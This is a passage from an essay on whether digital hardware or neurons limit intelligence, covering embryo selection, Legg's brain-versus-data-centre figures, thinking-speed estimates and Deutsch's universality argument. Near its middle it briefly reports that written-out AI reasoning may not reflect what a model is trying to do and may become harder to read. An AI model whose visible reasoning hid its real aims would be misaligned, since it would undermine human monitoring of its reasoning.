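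Actual predictors have done much worse. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated that choosing among ten embryos with the best score available in 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points. After allowing for eggs that fail, embryos that do not survive freezing, and miscarriages, it put the expected gain for real patients at less than one point. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) put the gain at about 2.5 points and stressed that a child from the chosen embryo might still score well above or below the prediction.

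Scores have improved since then, but it is easy to overestimate how much. A score may predict well partly because it reflects a family's wealth or ethnic background, which all of a couple's embryos share. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a survey of the companies that offer this service, explains that the proper test is whether a score can predict which of two siblings will do better. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that choosing among ten embryos with even an optimal score of the usual kind would gain about 6 points. A reader's comment in the magazine Aporia says the online calculator of one company, Herasight, gives about 7 points if the chosen embryo implants, which is slightly more than the supposed optimum. The two figures may differ in how they allow for errors in intelligence tests.

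The table extends both estimates to other numbers of embryos. The first column of gains uses Shulman and Bostrom's spread of predictions, 7.5 points. The second uses 3.9 points, the spread that would produce a gain of 6 points with ten embryos.

| Embryos | Gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Gain with an optimal score of the usual kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.0 |
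| 100 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.6 |

Couples rarely have even ten embryos to choose from, and most parents do not simply pick the one with the highest predicted IQ. Jonathan Anomaly discusses why in the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?* Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years.

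Repeating the process would have a much larger effect. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into sperm and eggs, and combine these to make new embryos. Each round might take six months or less, so ten rounds could fit into five years instead of the two or three centuries that ten ordinary generations take. If every round gained as much as the first, ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add 115 IQ points on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption, or 60 with the less accurate score. With a gain of 115 points, the average child would, at least on paper, be more able than anyone now alive.

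The later rounds would probably gain less than the earlier ones, because selection uses up the variation it works on. The scores might also become less reliable. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does, and each new mixing of genes weakens that link. Inbreeding is also a danger unless the process starts with many donors. The method depends on turning human stem cells into eggs and sperm reliably, which would take more than ten years and several breakthroughs, according to the forecast in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*.

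### A hundred standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu argues that genetic variants already present in the human population could combine to produce a person as far beyond John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. In Nautilus, he put the limit at roughly 100 standard deviations above average, or more than 1,000 IQ points, but acknowledged that IQ may mean nothing in that range.

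He supposes that *N* variants affect intelligence, and that the rarer version of each has frequency *p* and lowers intelligence by the same small amount. An average person then carries about *pN* harmful versions. Someone with none would be about √(*pN*) standard deviations above average, by the same calculation as for a mind without faults in the previous section.

Hsu estimates *N* at about 10,000. His figure of 100 standard deviations is √*N*, and he says that he left out *p* for simplicity. Including *p*, which he elsewhere takes to be between 0.1 and 0.2, lowers the limit to between 32 and 45 standard deviations. In his own worked example, an average person has 1,000 harmful variants and someone 3 standard deviations above average has 900, so removing all 1,000 would gain about 30 standard deviations. The estimate of *N* is also uncertain, because the signal Hsu used to obtain it was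 smaller than the statistical noise. If *N* were 2,500, the limit would be about 16 standard deviations for *p* = 0.1.

Sixteen would still be far beyond anyone who has ever lived. The more serious doubt is whether small effects keep adding up so far outside the range where anyone has measured them. Hsu gives two reasons to think they add up within that range. First, relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share, as they would if effects were additive. Second, when harmful variants are rare, any two of them seldom occur in the same person, so interactions between them contribute little to the differences between people.

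Both reasons concern real people. In Hsu's example, nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 harmful variants, and von Neumann might have had 800. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over so short a range. Nobody has observed what happens between 800 and zero, and correcting each variant might well help less as fewer remain.

Hsu's best reply comes from farming, where selective breeding has produced plants and animals far outside the range of the original populations. Breeders have selected maize for oil content for more than a hundred generations, and the difference between the high and low strains is now about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while modern hens lay almost one a day.

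These examples show that a large shift is possible, but also what can stop one. A hen needs about a day to form an egg, so laying rates have little room left to rise, however many favourable variants remain. Intelligence presumably has physical limits too, and even a brain grown from a perfect genome would have the same noisy channels and slow axons. Breeders also tested plants and birds in every generation and could discard combinations that went wrong. Setting thousands of human variants at once, as in Hsu's calculation, would skip those tests. Making the changes in stages would take human generations, since nobody can measure an embryo's intelligence until it has grown up.

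*Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) dismisses the whole idea, partly because nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 would mean. That is a fair objection to the number, but it does less to undermine Hsu's more modest claim that people abler than von Neumann are genetically possible. The harmful variants are real, and the ablest person so far is very unlikely to have had the best available combination of genes.

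No one can yet safely make thousands of changes to an embryo's genome. Current editing tools can make only a few at a time and can damage other parts of the genome. Synthesising an entire genome would avoid these problems, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that this would cost about a billion dollars and was decades away.

### Neurons in a dish

Living neurons can be grown and used outside a body. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs described DishBrain, a culture of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons growing on a chip covered with electrodes. Electrical signals from the chip indicated where the ball was in a simplified version of the video game Pong, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and a random one when it missed. Within about five minutes of play, the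 cultures kept the ball going longer than at the start, although they still missed often.

In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a machine that keeps neurons alive on a chip for months and lets customers program their inputs. Other researchers use organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In 2023 a team at Indiana University connected one to a computer in a system called Brainoware and used it to help recognise which of several people was speaking. Ordinary software did part of the work by learning to interpret the organoid's responses.

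None of this is close to general ability, and a shortage of neurons is only part of the reason. A honeybee has about a million neurons, hardly more than DishBrain, yet Fox notes that it can navigate mazes about as well as a mammal. Hiesinger would point out that a bee's neurons grew into a particular arrangement inside a body that could move and sense, whereas DishBrain's settled at random. Adding neurons is also difficult. Organoids have no working blood supply, so once they are more than a few millimetres across, the cells in the middle begin to starve.

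## What digital hardware can do that neurons cannot

A data centre, unlike a ball of lab-grown brain tissue, can keep growing because its owners can give each new row of machines its own power and cooling. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg used such differences to argue that human intelligence is not the upper limit of what is possible. He called the brain a "mobile processor" and compared it with a large data centre on four measures.

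| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 million watts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About 1 million |
| Signals per second on one channel | 100–200 | 10 billion | 50–100 million |
| Speed of signals | 30 metres a second | 300 million metres a second | 10 million |

High power use and weight are drawbacks. A data centre that needed 200 megawatts to do one brain's work would be ten million times less efficient than the brain. The figures matter here because they show how much hardware and power a builder can add, whereas a human brain is limited by the size of the skull and the energy the body can get from food.

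Legg thinks the data centre has the advantage on all four measures at once, but it cannot use its full size and full speed on the same task. Light travels 3 centimetres in a ten-billionth of a second, the time between signals on his fast channel. It takes a microsecond, or 10,000 of those intervals, to cross a building 300 metres long. A signal in the brain takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, which is only half the time between pulses in a neuron that fires 100 times a second. Signals therefore take much longer to cross the data centre than the brain, relative to the speed of each one's parts. If every step of a task needs an answer from the far side of the building, the data centre's lead is about 5,000 to one, rather than 10 million or 100 million to one. In practice the lead is smaller, because light is slower in glass fibre and switches add delays. Engineers use large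 machines most effectively by dividing work into parts that rarely need to communicate.

Genewein and colleagues give a longer list of digital advantages. An AI can take in and put out information faster, think faster, hold more in working memory, move to another computer, copy itself exactly and share what it learns. They point out that all these advantages grow as computers improve, so they expect the gap between people and machines to widen.

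### From clock rate to thinking speed

The clock in a leading AI chip ticks roughly 2 billion times a second, which is 20 million times the firing rate of a busy neuron, at 100 times a second. This ratio is a misleading measure of how much faster a machine could think, because a tick does far less than a neuron does when it fires. A machine that did think 20 million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in about a second and a half.

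Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They suppose that a computer needs a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to reproduce the effect of a single neural pulse. With a billion operations a second, the ratio is then

10<sup>9</sup> / (10<sup>2</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup>) = 10<sup>4</sup>,

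so a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They describe the assumption as very generous, and present the result as a point about what physics allows, not a prediction of what it would take to simulate a neuron in full.

Some of their assumptions understate the chip's speed advantage. One clock tick usually covers a chain of a dozen or more transistor switches, so a thousand switches would take far fewer than a thousand ticks. Other assumptions overstate the advantage. The fastest neurons can fire closer to a thousand times a second than a hundred, and if the exact millisecond of each pulse matters, the ratio falls to about 1,000.

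The calculation also leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, but would be surprised if the decision took well over a thousand steps in series. That seems reasonable. A neuron may combine 10,000 inputs, but a circuit that adds pairs of numbers in parallel can sum that many in 14 rounds. Even if the decision took another thousand steps, the ratio would only halve, to 5,000.

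A much bigger assumption is that every neuron has its own circuit, so that all of them can work at once. Ordinary chips keep a network's connections in memory and have to fetch them before using them. Suppose that a brain has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, that each takes one byte to store, and that the computer reads a synapse only when a pulse reaches it, which happens about seven times a second on average. Running the brain at its natural speed would then mean reading

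10<sup>14</sup> × 7 = 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes a second.

A leading AI chip can read very roughly 10<sup>13</sup> bytes a second from its memory, so 70 chips could read fast enough to simulate a human brain in real time, although holding all its connections would take several hundred. Running the simulation 10,000 times faster would take 700,000 chips. Pulses that take 1 to 5 milliseconds to cross a living brain would then have to travel between chips in 0.1 to 0.5 microseconds, during which light travels only 30 to 150 metres. A building with 700,000 chips would probably be larger than that, and delays in the network switches alone would use up most of the time.

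Yudkowsky and Soares say that 2025 hardware would already be enough to make digital minds overwhelmingly faster than biological ones. Running a simulated brain on standard chips at 100 times biological speed looks achievable, though 10,000 times looks out of reach. The 100-fold speedup would take about 7,000 chips, with at least 10 microseconds for each long-distance message. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it uses very simple neurons and assumes that the chips waste none of their capacity; the detailed model of a mouse's cortex ran 32 times slower than the mouse.

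AI systems that do not imitate neurons can avoid much of this work, but fetching data limits them too. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by that factor, while the raw arithmetic power of its chips grew only 2.6×. Counting arithmetic operations is therefore a poor way to estimate how fast a machine will think, and would have underestimated that year's improvement.

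A language model's speed advantage over a person depends on the task. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can read several books in seconds, while a person takes about six hours to read one. Models read so quickly because they process many words of a text in parallel. But they write one piece of a word at a time, each depending on the ones before, so they write roughly tens of times faster than a person, rather than thousands.

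A fast mind also has to wait for slower things, such as experiments, deliveries and other people's replies. If waiting takes up a fraction *w* of a project and the mind does the rest *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

If a tenth of the time a human spends on a project is waiting, a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human would still need about a tenth of the time to finish it. In mathematics, which involves little waiting, nearly all of the extra speed would be useful.

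### Mortal and immortal computation

A program can be copied to any working chip of the same type and produce the same results. No two transistors are exactly alike, but a digital circuit treats any voltage above a certain level as a 1 and any voltage below it as a 0, so the small differences between transistors don't affect the output.

Analogue hardware can represent a number as a voltage without rounding it, and multiply it by applying that voltage to a component whose conductance represents the second number. The resulting currents add up when they meet in one wire, without extra circuitry. A digital chip needs thousands of transistors to multiply and add. The analogue method uses less energy, but every flaw in a component affects the answer.

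Learning can compensate for such flaws. If one component passes 5 per cent too much current, training will simply set it lower. As *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains, this makes each network specific to the device it learned on. Suppose that a network needs a connection of strength *c* and that the component on device A is off by a fraction *e*<sub>A</sub>. Training will set the connection to *c*/(1 + *e*<sub>A</sub>). If engineers copy that setting to device B, the strength there will be

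*c*(1 + *e*<sub>B</sub>) / (1 + *e*<sub>A</sub>).

A copied connection keeps its correction for the original's error and also picks up the error of the copy. If the two errors are independent and each is typically about 5 per cent, the copied connections will typically be wrong by about 7 per cent, and in a network with many layers, the mistakes in each layer carry over to the next.

The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls analogue computation of this kind mortal and digital computation immortal. As *Mortal Computation* (2023) defines the terms, a mortal program's knowledge, behaviour and quirks disappear when its hardware fails, while anyone with a copy of an immortal program can run it on another machine. According to Mindplex's *Geoffrey Hinton on AI intelligence and superintelligence* (2025), Hinton considers the brain mortal and infers that nobody will ever upload a mind to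 a computer, because the strengths of a brain's connections are useful only with its particular neurons.

In reply to Hinton, the article argues that a good enough copy would be sufficient. An emulation could include each neuron's properties as well as the connections, and a computer can imitate an analogue device as closely as the device can be measured. Hinton's point therefore means that uploading would be harder, but it doesn't rule uploading out. The obstacle is the same shortage of measurements that already holds back brain emulation.

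An AI can be copied exactly only if it runs on digital hardware, so silicon alone does not make it immortal. An analogue silicon chip is as mortal as a brain. *Mortal Computation* suggests that general intelligence may require building AI on such chips to save energy. An AI built this way would have a different substrate from ours but still could not copy itself exactly.

### Sharing what many copies learn

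People share knowledge mainly through language, which is far slower than copying a neural network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In Nikolić's calculation, a five-word sentence carries about 61 bits, so someone who spoke one every two seconds would transmit about 30 bits a second. A network with a trillion 8-bit weights holds 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, which would take more than 8,000 years to dictate at that rate. A data-centre link that carries 400 billion bits a second could send them in 20 seconds.

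This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. A listener can learn a great deal from a short sentence by drawing on what she already knows, and many of a network's bits are redundant. But a copied network has every skill of the original as soon as it starts running, whereas a surgeon cannot pass on her skill in an afternoon, however well she explains it.

Copies can also learn together. During training, many copies of a network each study different examples, and each works out how it would change every weight to do better. They then average these proposals and all make the same change:

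*w* → *w* − *η*(*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + … + *g*<sub>*k*</sub>)/*k*.

Here *w* is a weight, *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g*<sub>*k*</sub> are the corrections that the *k* copies compute, and *η* sets the size of the step. After the update the copies are still identical, and each has learned something from all the examples. This works because a given weight has the same role in every copy. Synapses in two people's brains don't correspond in this way, so averaging them would make no sense even if it were physically possible.

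Pooling what copies learn has diminishing returns. Averaging the corrections proposed by *k* copies reduces random error by a factor of √*k*, so 10,000 copies produce a correction with 100 times less random error than one copy's. They do not learn 10,000 times faster, because even a perfectly accurate correction is only one step. The copies also have to stay similar. If they learn separately for too long, the same weight may do different things in different copies, and averaging the weights can destroy what the copies have learned. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI cannot always learn to make decisions from records of another's experience, since a record may not show which results the decisions caused.

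Digital hardware can also run more copies of an AI, and this gets cheaper every year. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of computing for a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four annually. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Faster communication may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence that people form deep models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit may not need to find the few ideas that matter. Language models seem to handle human abstractions well, but they learned them from human writing, so they are weak evidence of what abstractions a machine would develop by itself.

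### Editing and inspecting a digital mind

At one byte per weight, a complete copy of a trillion-weight network takes up a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard disk, so its owners can easily keep old versions. They can also change any weight. Changing a specific fact stored in the network is harder, because a network usually spreads each fact over many weights and uses the same weights for other things.

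Digital systems can avoid part of this problem by keeping information outside the network, in files or databases that engineers can easily search and correct. They can also hold far more in working memory than a person can. But a system may still be poor at keeping its own memory up to date. In the podcast, Legg called today's models "relatively static objects" and said they are worse than people at learning new skills over a long period. He suggested storing new experiences in a separate memory and gradually training them into the network.

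Inspection has a similar limitation. Researchers can read every weight in a network without damaging it and record everything it does as it runs. But they can't understand the network just by having a trillion exact numbers, any more than they could understand a brain from a complete list of its synapses.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it easier for people to follow. Legg hopes to use this to make AI safer, but he warns that someone has to check whether the written reasoning reflects what the system is trying to do. The advantage may also shrink as models improve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about disclosures by two leading AI companies, reports that OpenAI's more advanced models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and that the written reasoning of one of them, GPT-6 Astra, had become somewhat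 harder to read.

### How much of AI's progress comes from hardware

According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in what AI models can do. If he is right, AI's improvement is weaker evidence that substrate is decisive than it would be if better hardware were the main cause. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations each, including some of the most capable models of their time. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

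The figures he published show how much ability can rise while loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, hardly changes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On Anthropic's version of a general index of ability, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. The later models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Reinforcement learning is a better method, but it also takes a lot of computing, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

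Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two statistically. They put 179 models on one scale of ability, using results from 38 tests, and assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on the computing *F* that went into training it:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

The number *k* says how much extra computing helps, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that shared the same algorithms and data, and got an average of 0.168. They then found that *b* had risen by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

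*e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6.

The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year in total, so better algorithms account for a little over half of the rise. The rest is consistent with the growth in computing. Developers have roughly quadrupled the computing used for their largest training runs each year, which adds 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23, and brings the sum to 0.53. The estimate is very uncertain because *k* differed a good deal between families of models. The annual saving could be anywhere from nothing to a factor of 50.

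Growth in computing itself has two sources, better chips and more money. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improvements multiply the computing power per dollar by 1.5 a year, that spending on hardware grows 2.5 times a year, and that algorithms become three to six times more efficient. Because these factors multiply, taking their logarithms gives each one's share of the total:

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share if algorithms improve 3 times | Share if algorithms improve 6 times |
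|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.5 | 17% | 13% |
| More spending on hardware | 2.5 | 38% | 29% |
| Better algorithms | 3–6 | 45% | 58% |

Other figures suggest that algorithms account for a larger share of progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that figure replaces the separate factors for chips and spending, algorithms account for between 55 and 66 per cent of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60 or 80 per cent. On any of these estimates, improvements in the chips themselves account for a fairly small part.

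### Why the two are hard to separate

Better algorithms often help only when there is a lot of computing power to run them. By an earlier estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main innovations of that period on small networks and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations it had not tested still gave less than a 100-fold gain.

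Most of the missing improvement seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The most important was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word after another, to transformers, which can process the words together. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the scale of 2023, this move and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text together explained 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct. The percentage is on a logarithmic scale, and it relies on projecting from networks with fewer than 30 million weights to vastly larger ones. But if it is roughly right, most of the algorithmic progress of those years would have been nearly useless on the computers of 2012.

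The effect that Gundlach and colleagues found may matter less for progress from now on. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably compare each new algorithm with the one they were using a few months earlier, when their computers were not much smaller. Their estimates of progress would then include little of this effect. Davidson is guessing at how the companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

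Hardware also affects which algorithms people discover. Researchers need computers to find out whether an idea works, which is one reason why Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A model that Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* makes the rate of progress in software proportional to

(labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research computing)<sup>0.45</sup>.

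A laboratory with the same researchers but a tenth of the computing power would improve its algorithms only about 35 per cent as fast. This figure depends on assumed exponents, but some dependence on computing power seems hard to avoid.

In *The hardware is the software*, Lavdevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) suggest that the physics of hardware has arguably been the main force behind modern AI. In their view, the most successful algorithms are those that make the best use of the available machines. The chess computer Deep Blue succeeded with a method that was not very brain-like but suited its specially built chips. Neural networks took off after 2012, when researchers ran them on graphics chips, which are very good at the large matrix multiplications these networks need. On this account, crediting the algorithm alone is misleading, because its advantage often comes from how well it uses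 a particular substrate.

### What this means for the importance of substrate

Silicon chips alone are not enough to produce superior intelligence. Computers in the 1990s had the same basic substrate as today's, with signals millions of times faster than a neuron's, yet they could not hold a conversation. They already had several of the advantages in Legg's comparison, but nobody knew how to use them.

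The estimates of 13 and 17 per cent above measure only what changed from year to year. AI ran on digital chips throughout, so the estimates don't show how much of its ability depends on them. A large part of the growth also came from spending more on hardware, which is itself an advantage of the substrate, since no one can buy more neurons for a person.

Most of the algorithms behind recent progress in AI probably could not run on neurons. They rely on backpropagation, and *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* finds that more brain-like alternatives, which would suit analogue hardware, do not necessarily match it on digital chips. They also rely on enormous amounts of text. A large language model learns from roughly ten trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping about 76,000 years to read, so neurons are far too slow to learn this way,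 however good the algorithm.

Brains don't need to learn that way, since a child becomes fluent after hearing a tiny fraction of that many words. The dependence on digital hardware therefore comes from the methods that have worked for machines so far. A brain with better learning rules might still reach the same level, and how far machines could go with an algorithm that learned as much from each word as a child does remains unknown.

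## Whether more speed and memory make a mind more intelligent

Chips can give a mind more speed and memory, but it is not obvious that either makes it more intelligent. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, though he thinks growth in one could help growth in the other. He imagines machines that each need two years of subjective time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first successor takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so ten generations take just under four years. The tenth successor is 1,024 times as fast as the original machine but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. If each design had only doubled the speed, the tenth successor would be the original mind running 1,024 times as fast.

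### A very fast dog

How much more speed would help depends on the mind. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would pass in under nine hours. Vinge plainly doubted that it would produce such insight, unless someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

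In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, the physicist gives an example that suggests why more speed might not make a mind more intelligent. A dog stuck in a bush shakes itself until it gets free because it has no concept of briefly making matters worse to get out, and a faster dog would only shake faster.

Suppose that a mind has a chance *p* of solving a problem each time it tries, and can tell when it has succeeded. After *k* independent attempts, its chance of having solved the problem is

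1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A faster mind can make more attempts at a problem in the same time. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, and *p* is one in a thousand, ten thousand attempts make success almost certain. Speed is therefore very valuable to a mind that already has some chance of solving the problem, but it doesn't help if *p* is zero.

The programmer Hal Finney thought that people are sometimes in the dog's position. In a message that Hara Ra (1997) quotes, he argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought. Vinge thought that a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would soon find a way to talk them into letting him out. But he guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and he told Wired that people lack the depth to make use of a 10,000-year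 lifespan, which would be "like playing a tape loop forever".

History gives some reason to be more optimistic about fast human minds. People with much the same brains went from the first farms to quantum theory in about 10,000 years. But that progress took billions of people, most of whom made no major discoveries, and each generation brought new minds to old problems. This history is better evidence for what a large population of fast minds could do than for what one fast mind could do alone.

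### Twenty poodles

Bostrom's *Genius dogs* (1997) describes how dogs could run a simulation of a human genius without becoming any cleverer themselves. Together they would act as a universal Turing machine, a very simple device that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on a tape, one at a time. Twenty poodles would learn the machine's basic operations, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Engineers would then upload the dogs' brains to an enormous computer and speed them up. Since a dog will eventually get bored and make mistakes, the majority would decide each step, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock.

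The dogs would need to be very fast. On the simple estimate in the previous section, running a human brain means reading about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses a second. If the dogs together read one synapse a second, they would take 22 million years to produce one second of the genius's thought. If they were sped up a million times, they would still take 22 years.

Bostrom's poodles and Vinge's dog do not contradict each other, because the poodles succeed by running a program that someone else supplies, without understanding what it does. Speed and memory are enough to run a more intelligent mind once its program exists, but not to invent that program.

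### Deutsch's universality argument

Deutsch denies that people stand to any machine as dogs stand to people. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) and in the interview with Patel, he argues roughly as follows:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. The brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation that another computer can.
3. People can create any explanation that any mind can create. Deutsch calls such minds universal explainers.
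4. So no machine can understand anything that people could not in principle understand, and a machine can surpass them only in speed and memory.

Anyone who accepts premise 1 should readily accept premise 2, because a patient person with enough scrap paper can follow the rules of a Turing machine. But premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because the poodles can also carry out any computation and they explain nothing. alanf, a forum commenter who defends Deutsch, points out that Deutsch does not confuse the two kinds of universality.

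Deutsch supports premise 3 mostly by arguing against the alternative. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that our brains might be unable to understand some of reality, as a chimpanzee's is unable to understand quantum theory. Deutsch replied that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something else, he argued, then part of the world is inexplicable, and believing that is like believing in the supernatural.

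He does not think this needs a special kind of brain. He guesses that someone could turn an ape into a person by making intricate changes to its neurons, because people never use all their memory at once. So he and Vinge roughly agree that the dog needs rewiring and that more speed can't substitute for it.

If Deutsch is right, what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence is impossible, at least in principle, and only the fast and collective forms remain. A machine's only lasting advantage over people would then be its hardware, because people could learn any better methods or additional knowledge it had.

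Deutsch expects people to catch up in hardware as well, since they can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain so easily, and the physics of neurons supports him. Axons can be made only slightly faster, so a person who wanted to think a thousand times faster would have to move most of their thinking off neurons. Deutsch's argument therefore makes the substrate more important, because if minds can differ only in speed and memory, anyone who stays with neurons will fall behind.

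### When more speed changes what a mind can do

Universality in principle does not account for how long a computation takes. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog critique of Deutsch, compares his view to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, although some are far slower and have much less memory than others. Deutsch concedes part of this. He told Patel that people could not solve some travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, within the age of the universe.

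Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The table shows the largest problem a mind could solve in a fixed time if it ran a million times faster, assuming the largest it can solve in that time now is size 40.

| Time needed for size *n* grows as | Largest size at normal speed | Largest size at a million times the speed |
|---|---|---|
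| *n* | 40 | 40 million |
| *n*<sup>2</sup> | 40 | 40,000 |
| *n*<sup>3</sup> | 40 | 4,000 |
| 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 40 | About 60 |

In the first three rows, the faster mind can do things that the slower one could not finish in a lifetime, so the difference in speed amounts to a difference in ability. In the last row, a million-fold advantage hardly matters.

Checking every possible trip is even worse than the case in the last row. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> round trips. A mind that could check them all would manage only 24 cities if it ran a million times faster. A better method builds the best trip out of the best partial trips and takes about *n*<sup>2</sup>2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. If each step takes as long as checking one trip, the mind could use this method to solve the problem for 44 cities without the extra speed, provided it had room to store nearly 800 trillion intermediate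 results. On problems like this, finding a better method helps far more than a million-fold increase in speed.

These counts are for finding an exact answer in the worst case, and real problems are often easier. Programs have found the shortest trip through some sets of tens of thousands of cities, again because of better methods, which rule out most trips without checking them.

Memory can set a harder limit than speed. A computer with *b* bits of memory can be in only 2<sup>*b*</sup> different states. If it follows fixed rules and gets no new input, it must repeat itself after at most that many steps, like Vinge's tape loop, and running it longer achieves nothing. A whole brain has so many possible states that it would never reach this limit, but someone who reasons with only a few items in mind can easily repeat the same thoughts. Writing things down removes the limit as long as there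 is more paper.

### How much a person can grasp at once

Notes can't fully replace a larger working memory. One commenter in the forum discussion says that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably compute *A*(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function far too large to write out in the observable universe. He still wouldn't understand the result, because understanding something means fitting it into a picture of the world.

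Another commenter imagines teaching advanced physics to himself as a small child. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols without knowing why, but could not work out a step he had forgotten. Deutsch has a good answer, which is that the child did eventually understand, after years of learning. But the child's brain also matured in those years, so the example doesn't show that learning alone was enough.

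The limit may matter more for making discoveries than for understanding them. Suppose a discovery depends on noticing how six facts fit together, any five of them give no clue, and the six are among a thousand facts in someone's notes. There are about 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways to choose six facts from a thousand. Trying them all at one combination a second would take 43 million years, and someone a million times faster would need 43 years. A person who could tell in advance which 900 facts to ignore would need only 38 years at ordinary speed. In this example, good judgement about what to ignore shortens the search slightly more than a million-fold increase in speed does.

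That judgement is much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Deutsch could say that it is a kind of knowledge, which others can acquire, but that makes little practical difference if some people or machines have much more of it and acquiring it takes longer than a lifetime.

### If everyone is universal, why do people differ?

Patel challenged Deutsch on this, citing a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that brain damage can limit what a person can learn, but that a fifth of the population cannot be brain-damaged. He thinks the rest differ in "software", meaning their ideas, interests and culture. He gave the example of relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages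 they had never wanted to speak.

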